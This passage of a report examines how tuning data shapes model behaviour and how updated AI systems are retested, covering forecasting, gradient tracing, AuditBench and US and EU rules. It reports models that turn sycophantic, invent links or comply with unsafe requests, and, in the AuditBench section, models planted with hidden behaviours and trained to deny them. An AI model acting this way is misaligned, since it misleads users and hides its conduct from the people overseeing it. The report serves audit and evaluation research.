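$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for } i \in B_k \;-\; \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for } i \notin B_k.$$

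A large positive value suggests that training will make the model express $m$ more on topic $k$. Subtracting the mean for other topics removes slants common to the whole dataset, such as those that arise because the better answers are usually longer.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, the tuning data released with Olmo 3, then trained a Llama model on the data and compared its answers before and after the preference stage. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which predicts how answers to particular kinds of prompt will change, accounted for 58 per cent. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

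The screening also revealed real faults in a widely used dataset. Some pairs favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model trained on the dataset refused fewer harmful requests than before. Other pairs favoured replies that flattered people with speculative physics theories, or answers on sensitive subjects that included web links, nearly all of them invented.

The researchers measured the changes on prompts taken from the same data, so the figure of 90 per cent applies only to their predictions of what the model would learn on the subjects the data cover. Predicting side effects on other subjects is harder, and this result does not establish whether the method can do it.

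The team could not always remove a fault it knew about. It could restore and even strengthen the refusals by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training. For four faults tied to particular kinds of prompt, its best remedy made a statistically clear difference to only one of them, the invented links. Removing the examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not fully eliminate that behaviour, probably because an earlier stage of tuning had contained many more such examples.

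Counting the examples on a topic is not a good substitute for these methods. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for learned behaviours in a tuned model's weights. It found political content in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of samples from an OLMo model's tuning data, but no corresponding change in the weights.

### Forecasters trained on earlier results

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of tuning's effects with what happened, as weather forecasters do to improve their forecasts. The team tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. This gave over 5,000 forecasting questions with known answers. Each asks whether tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given misbehaviour, by more than harmless tuning does.

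Frontier models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. Their AUC ranged from 0.48, about the level of guessing, to 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

The good result for GPT-5.6 Sol in Ye and colleagues' trial does not contradict this, because the tasks differ. Each dataset in that trial caused one of eight known behaviours, and the model had only to pick which. Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to predict whether anything would happen at all, as a developer with a new dataset must, and in about 78 per cent of the test cases nothing did.

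Chen and colleagues' own forecaster splits the task into parts. An AI agent samples and searches the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A model then scores how coherently the data push towards the misbehaviour in question ($\gamma$), and the highest such score for any misbehaviour serves as a measure of how broadly the data corrupt ($B$). Two further numbers are how often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier tuning runs ($r$) and how often the untuned model already shows it ($b$). A logistic regression fitted to past results combines them:

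$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1\gamma + w_2 B + w_3 r + w_4 b)}}.$$

The researchers tested the forecaster on the five strongest models and on held-out datasets. Its AUC was 0.801, and its probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. It also did better than forecasters that had information on how weaker models had behaved after tuning on the same data.

In a test set where half the cases showed the misbehaviour, it was right 69.7 per cent of the time. This is an average of two rates: the share of real problems it caught and the share of harmless cases it cleared. Suppose that both were 69.7 per cent, so that it raised a false alarm in 30.3 per cent of harmless cases. With the misbehaviour appearing in 22 per cent of cases, as in the original test set, the share of alarms that were correct would be

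$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.697}{0.22 \times 0.697 + 0.78 \times 0.303} \approx 0.39.$$

About three in five predictions of the misbehaviour would be false. When the forecast was that it would not occur, the chance of it would still be about 11 per cent, half what it was before the forecast.

The forecaster's signals also helped a model pick out bad examples. The model flagged examples among 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for tuning data. Removing them led to the least misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions in all four models tested, with one tie. But the advantage over deleting the same number at random was mixed, and in open-ended conversations the improvement was within the margin of error.

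These trials all involved tuning on 1,000 written examples, and the bad datasets contained bad behaviour that a careful reader could in principle recognise. Nobody has shown that the forecaster would flag as suspicious a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the examples

Once a tuned model has misbehaved, the developer knows what to look for and can search the data for its cause. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3 by matching descriptions of answers. Other methods use gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. If $\phi$ measures the bad behaviour and $\ell(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$, the influence of $z$ is approximately

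$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Calculating $H$ is very expensive, so many methods leave it out and simply ask whether the two gradients point the same way.

To check such a score, researchers remove the suspected examples and train again. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, repeating each experiment 12 times with different seeds and orderings. A model tuned on all the examples gave misaligned answers to about 45 per cent of general questions. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

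The examples differ in their effect, but the team could not trace the whole problem to a small group of them. Training on only the low-scoring examples still produced a misaligned model. The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores worked best on the model used to compute them, so a developer can't simply publish a list of dangerous examples for everyone else to delete.

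How harmful a training example looks is also different from how much harm it does to the tuned model. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a commercial-style content filter, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence score. Yet removing examples by influence score changed the tuned model's behaviour at least as much as removing them with WildGuard.

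Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made the method fast enough for a full tuning set. They calculated compressed gradients for all 939,343 of Tülu 3's examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors, using only the last four blocks of a model's layers. They first tested the method on the insecure-code experiment, comparing each training example's gradient with those of the tuned model's harmful answers on other subjects. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

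They then removed the 20 per cent of Tülu 3's data whose gradients best matched those of a set of unsafe answers. Models tuned on the rest were harder to trick into giving harmful answers and largely kept their abilities. The success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22 per cent. Filtering with a language model that read the examples worked less well. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which few reviewers would suspect. But they removed about 188,000 examples, many of which were probably harmless.

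Tuning on a small number of harmless-looking examples can make a model much easier to attack. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who used gradients to select 100 such examples. Attacks on a model tuned on these succeeded over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model tuned on 100 random examples. Lists and mathematics questions were especially common among the selected examples.

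Tracing an answer back to training data can also pick up the wrong feature of the answer. Kowal and colleagues traced a tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which happened to mention identity checks and privacy law. The standard method led to training data about legal terms and tax relief. When they traced the "evil" direction in the model's activations instead of the exact words, the leading topics in the data were oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

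### What reading the data can replace

Examining a dataset can replace some training runs. If an agent's report or an internal score shows that the data would push a model strongly towards deception, the developer can repair the data without training a deceptive model first. The check takes minutes or hours and, for a large model, costs far less than tuning. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads the developer to look more closely at the data, but it does more if the developer discards useful examples each time.

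An all-clear based on the training data can't replace a test of the tuned model. Even after an all-clear from the best forecaster so far, each misbehaviour it was asked about would still have a roughly one in nine chance of appearing, and the all-clear doesn't cover any others. In a sample from Ye and colleagues' enlarged collection, the datasets caused an average of four behaviours besides the target, so a reader who correctly predicted one problem could easily have missed the others.

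Better reviewers would reduce these errors but could not eliminate them, because the data don't fully determine how the model behaves. The same examples had different effects in different models, and sometimes in the same model tuned twice. In reinforcement learning, a reviewer also has to check the answers the model produces during training for unwanted habits.

Testing can't replace reading the data either. A test can show that a model flatters physicists, but not which of several hundred thousand examples caused this. To find them, the developer needs the training data, including data from earlier stages of tuning, and a copy of the model from before the change.

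## Testing a system again after its data change

Retraining gives a system new weights, so a test of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. The National Academies committee concludes in its 2023 report on the Air Force that testers must evaluate a retrained model "under both previous and newly-observed conditions". For example, testers of a ship classifier retrained on Arctic photographs should check that it recognises ships among sea ice and still recognises them in the tropics.

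Another chapter of the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) calls for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. The committee heard that a model's performance could change significantly with every update. More data usually helps, but corrupted or poisoned data can make a model much worse, especially if nobody notices it.

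### What the Air Force lacked, and what the Pentagon has written since

In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. The Air Force had for decades tested aircraft in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification, and operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. A system that passes both goes to a unit that operates and maintains it. Maintaining an AI model includes monitoring and retraining it, and the committee found that these units had neither the trained people nor the equipment for either.

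For systems that can kill, or whose failure would endanger a mission or people's safety, the committee wants an operational test before any substantive update goes into service. To save time, this could be a short test in a digital twin. The committee expects the amount of testing to depend on how much has changed, and it expects that later updates will usually need less testing than early ones.

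Simulated tests can mislead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When researchers put it in a real aircraft, the manoeuvres that had impressed them in simulation often made the safety pilot switch it off.

The Pentagon has since written much of the missing guidance in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Test plans must state when and how often a model trains, which regression tests follow, and how the training and test data differ, for instance in provenance. Programme managers must also decide which events after release will trigger new tests.

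According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one result. Testers must therefore choose what to test.

### A sequence of tests

The faults in earlier sections suggest the following sequence, which moves from tests a developer can repeat cheaply to checks in real use.

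| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old tests | Lost skills, and side effects that an existing test covers | A bias that the old tests share | Computing time |
| Use test data of independent origin | Shortcuts tied to the source of the training pool | Shortcuts common to both sources, such as chest drains | Collection and labelling |
| Score groups that experts name | Failures hidden in an average | Groups that nobody names | Enough cases from each group |
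| Probe other subjects | Side effects of tuning | Behaviour that needs an unknown cue | Many conversations, and people to check the leads |
| Train with and without the new data | The data responsible for a change | A bias already in the older data | Extra training runs |
| Release in stages | Rare faults and unforeseen conditions | Harm that users like or do not notice | Risk to the first users |
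| Monitor, with the old version ready | Drift and feedback | Concept drift, if nobody collects new labels | Fresh labels and upkeep |

### Repeating the old tests

Testers learn more from the old tests if they compare the two versions case by case. Suppose that on 2,000 old photographs, a retrained ship classifier corrects 80 of its predecessor's mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Its accuracy rises by

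$$\frac{80-60}{2000} = 1 \text{ percentage point},$$

with a standard error of about $\sqrt{80+60}/2000$, or 0.6 points, so the gain could be luck. The 60 new mistakes are worth examining anyway. If 45 of them are pictures of trawlers, retraining has probably made the model worse at recognising trawlers, even though the total went up.

Once automated, these tests take little time to run. The National Academies committee reports that one developer on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But such automated tools measured only the model's accuracy in isolation, so they could not show how it would behave as part of a larger weapon or intelligence system.

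A test also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a version too poor for release has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer retrains five times and the attempts are equally poor and independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent.

### Finding data of independent origin

To prevent this, the Pentagon's manual distinguishes two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share an ordinary test set, which may come from the same population as the training data. Testers keep a second, independent set to themselves. It must share no examples with the other sets, must represent operational conditions, and should include unfamiliar and faulty inputs.

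Secrecy alone would not be enough. In the invented example of the two cameras, the camera rule would work just as well on photographs the tester had kept secret if they came from the same pool. The requirement to represent operational conditions therefore matters more for hidden bias, and a tester needs the provenance of both sets to check it.

Independent data are expensive mostly because people have to collect and label them. To measure an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within two points either way, a tester needs roughly 860 cases. If three experts each spend two minutes on every case, labelling takes 86 hours. Testers can reuse most of this work for the next update if nobody has used the results to tune the model. Under the manual, testers may also let the independent set grow over time, which would help it keep up with changing conditions.

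### Testing the groups that experts name

Testing each group separately requires enough cases from each. Suppose a group's error rate rose from 5 per cent before retraining to 10 per cent after it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 185 cases from the group. If the group makes up 2 per cent of inputs, a random sample would need about 9,250 cases to include that many, so deliberately looking for cases from the group is much less work.

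Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more cases to detect a real difference. Testers can instead treat the first alarm as provisional and repeat the test on new cases from that group.

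### Measuring whether a bias has changed

Some changes in bias are so small that what a tester finds depends on how they measure it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked language models whether claims already rated by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, were true. Each claim came with an invented profile of its poster. The researchers compared posters with lower-status jobs, such as line cook, to those with higher-status jobs, such as accountant.

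Let $g$ be how much more strongly a model judges a claim to be false when the poster has a lower-status job. The effect of post-training is

$$\Delta = g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}.$$

The researchers measured the gap in probit units, in which 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when a model is undecided. The gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu 3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo 2 32B, which share post-training data. It did not rise when Meta tuned Tülu 3's base model with its own recipe ($\Delta = -0.002$), so the tuning recipe must be responsible for the rise.

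These are changes of less than one percentage point, and training also alters a model's reactions to details that cannot matter. At an earlier stage of the project, the models' reaction to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour had shifted by up to 0.029, which is more than either job effect. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore used colour, star sign, season and pet as controls. From the changes in the model's reactions to these, they estimated the ordinary drift,

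$$\sigma_{\text{drift}}^2 = \max\!\left(0,\ \overline{\Delta_{\text{control}}^2} - \overline{SE_{\text{control}}^2}\right),$$

where $SE$ is the standard error and the bars denote averages. They counted a job effect only if

$$\Delta - 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \sigma_{\text{drift}}^2} > 0.$$

For OLMo 2, the drift was 0.006 and the left-hand side was 0.002, so the effect barely passed. It also appeared in two earlier runs, the second on new claims, which makes it more credible. With a drift of 0.029, the same change would have been indistinguishable from noise.

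Rescaling can create an effect where there is none. Post-training usually makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, and its answers become more decisive. It is tempting to assume that the old bias should grow in proportion, by a factor $s$, and to count only the remainder as new bias:

$$g_{\text{after}} - s\,g_{\text{before}} = \Delta - (s-1)\,g_{\text{before}}.$$

If the old gap was not zero, the last term can create or reverse an effect. In one small model, with $s$ at about 2.5, rescaling produced an apparent job effect of 0.069. The raw change was only 0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. These figures imply an old gap of about −0.039, which the formula turned into an apparent new bias of the opposite sign. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the raw change first and any rescaled figure only as a secondary check.

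Testers should also report the gap before and after training. In a further test on 400 new claims, OLMo 2's gap went from −0.009 before post-training to 0.014 afterwards. The negative value means that the base model slightly favoured people with lower-status jobs. In its true-or-false verdicts, that advantage fell from 0.9 points to 0.1. A tester who reported only the change in the gap would describe the model as more biased, although its verdicts had become more even.

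Five of the 11 models that the researchers tried were unsuitable for the test because they failed a basic check. For example, some could not tell true claims from false ones or ignored a poster's record of false posts. These models still produced plausible-looking effects, so a bias test needs a positive control, which is a difference that any working model should react to.

### Looking for behaviour outside the subject of the data

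The steps so far measure something the tester has already named. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an auditor can discover an unnamed behaviour. It uses 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers planted the behaviours by tuning Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrated them or on documents that described them. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

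The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and audited every model 16 times in each. The table gives the success rates for six of the set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| A second model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0 |
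| A second model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2 |
| A second model supplies many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools used simple techniques. Without a second model to write the prompts, the agent did no better with these techniques than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text continuation, the agent never used it.

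Some tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Testers would probably do better to run separate audits with different tools and combine the findings.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, trained on documents, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Real tuning data usually consist of example answers, so they are more like the demonstrations.

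One case shows how the tuning data could help an auditor. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditing agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the training data. The tool had recovered a cue from the tuning data that a developer with access to those data could look up.

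The agent in AuditBench did not have the tuning data and usually did not have the model from before tuning. A developer testing an update should have both. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after tuning. The agent identified the subject of the tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. A developer's success rate might therefore be higher than these figures.

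In other ways the benchmark may be too easy. Behaviours planted by narrow tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge from a large mixture of data. An audit could also count as successful with only one correct guess in ten, and someone would have to investigate all ten. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the results don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless update.

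### Training with and without the new data

If a test finds a change, the developer still needs to know whether the new data caused it. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 conversations used for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning for the source of the job effect. Lower-status jobs appeared in only 0.43 per cent of users' messages, and no single source paired them with doubting replies. They conclude that the cause is probably spread across the data. Retraining with and without the suspected examples would settle the question, but they leave that to future work.

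The version without the new data should train for just as long, on ordinary examples. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of the added data with those of extra training, which can itself cause drift. The secure-code control in the experiments on insecure code served this purpose.

Each version also needs several runs, because the random seed affects the result. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on the same data and $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, the number of runs of each version is roughly

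$$k \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ at one percentage point and $\delta$ at two, $k$ is about 4, so the developer needs eight runs in total, or a few more to allow for the small sample. A developer can afford that many runs for a ship classifier but seldom for a large language model. The developer could instead repeat only the last stage of tuning or use a smaller model, though side effects often differ between models.

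When an update has several parts, removing them one at a time from the full update is a better test than adding them one at a time to the old version. In the invented calculation for GPT-4o's two new reward signals, adding either signal alone did no harm, but removing either from the full mixture would have restored the candid answer, showing that both contributed to the harm.

### Releasing in stages and being ready to withdraw

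Rare faults may appear only in large-scale use. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance that it occurs at least once. A service with a million uses a day could send 1 per cent of them to the new version and reach that number in three days. The fault would occur three times on average, compared with about 300 times in three days of full release.

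The first users should be a random sample. If they are volunteers or the company's own staff, the trial introduces its own distribution shift. The developer also needs a measure of success that was not used in training, since users' ratings made the faulty GPT-4o look good. For a system whose mistakes could injure someone, the developer can first run the new version alongside the old one and act only on the old one's outputs. This can reveal where the versions disagree, but not how people would respond to the new one.

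Monitoring has to continue after full release because conditions may change again. The Department of Defense requires its testers to support timely detection of data drift and ways of returning a system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. People who label new cases to check for concept drift should not see the model's answers, because its mistakes may influence their labels.

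A developer can withdraw a faulty version quickly only if it has kept the previous weights, along with the software and system prompt that ran with them. Even after the withdrawal, records that the faulty version influenced remain in the data for the next round of training. In the invented medical example, doctors had entered the model's false alarms as diagnoses. The provenance record should therefore include which version was in use when each record entered the data, so that the developer can exclude or correct the affected records.

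### Rules for changed systems in the United States and Europe

The Pentagon's manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, for which test procedures were not yet mature. It would therefore not cover the chatbots and coding assistants described in this report, which are also the models the department wants to update fastest. In a January 2026 strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the latest commercial models be available within 30 days of public release.

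Hegseth's memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" in a passage about eliminating "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself counts as an obstacle, although the passage could mean removing obstacles to testing. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) tells defence contractors that a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of the manual, but it could not waive the binding AI cybersecurity requirements in the 2026 defence act, which Courtney (2026) discusses alongside the 30-day rule.

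The department has few people to oversee all this. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In March 2026, the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year, after GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had recommended more iterative testing of weapons. A bill from October would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors but make the accompanying guidance voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

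The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get changes authorised in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data, retrain and test the device, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still normally needs a new application.

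The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes and also sets duties about data. The data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must document where the data came from and examine them for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

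A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

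The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A high-risk system already on the market generally comes under the Act only after a significant change to its design, so retraining could bring it under the Act.

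The rules for general-purpose models use a different threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that tunes someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Tuning a large model on 6,000 examples of insecure code would use a tiny fraction of that.

### Full retesting or limits agreed in advance

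Repeating every test after every update is the most cautious policy only if the tests can finish before the next update. If a full programme of tests takes 60 days and a supplier releases a new model every 30, the testers will always be approving a model that is already out of date. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves even less time.

Delaying an update to test it also has risks. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, the fault stays in service during testing. John Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues that a model without regular updates goes stale and that an adversary will learn to corrupt it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he says he expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years" and suggests training people to test them within military units. He also warns that the race with China could cut testing short.

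Limits agreed in advance allow faster updates and make it harder to excuse a poor result after seeing it. But their value depends on the measures they use. For instance, a plan to release the pneumonia detector if its AUC on the two hospitals' combined X-rays rose would have approved a model that had mostly learned to tell the hospitals apart. Measuring AUC within each hospital would have shown almost no improvement.

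A series of individually acceptable updates can also add up to an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If a rule allows each version to be half a point less accurate than the last, twelve monthly updates could lower accuracy by six points without breaking it. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with its predecessor and with a fixed reference, but the reference must be demanding enough. According to the National Academies committee, Project Maven users accepted updates that performed adequately compared with the methods they had used before AI. That standard would let a retrained model get worse as long as it still did well enough against the old methods.

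The amount of new data is a poor guide to how much testing an update needs. The committee sensibly advises matching testing to the scope of the change, but a few hundred examples in nearly a million changed how Tülu 3 described its maker. The Commission's threshold has the same weakness because it is based on computing power rather than changes in behaviour.

Changes in provenance would be a better trigger. If an update adds more data from documented sources under the same rules, a short set of old tests, group scores and probes may be enough. A new source, teacher model, labelling rule, filter or reward signal should lead to the full sequence. This rule would have covered the GPT-4o update that introduced a reward based on users' ratings, and Cursor's decision to discard invalid tool calls. Since batches from the same source can still have different effects, developers should also run the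 full sequence at regular intervals, and more often where a failure would do more harm.

Urgent updates need their own procedure, and the committee recommends that it cover the data, the retraining and the extra tests required. One option is to release the update only for the task that needs it and keep the old version for everything else until testers finish the remaining steps.
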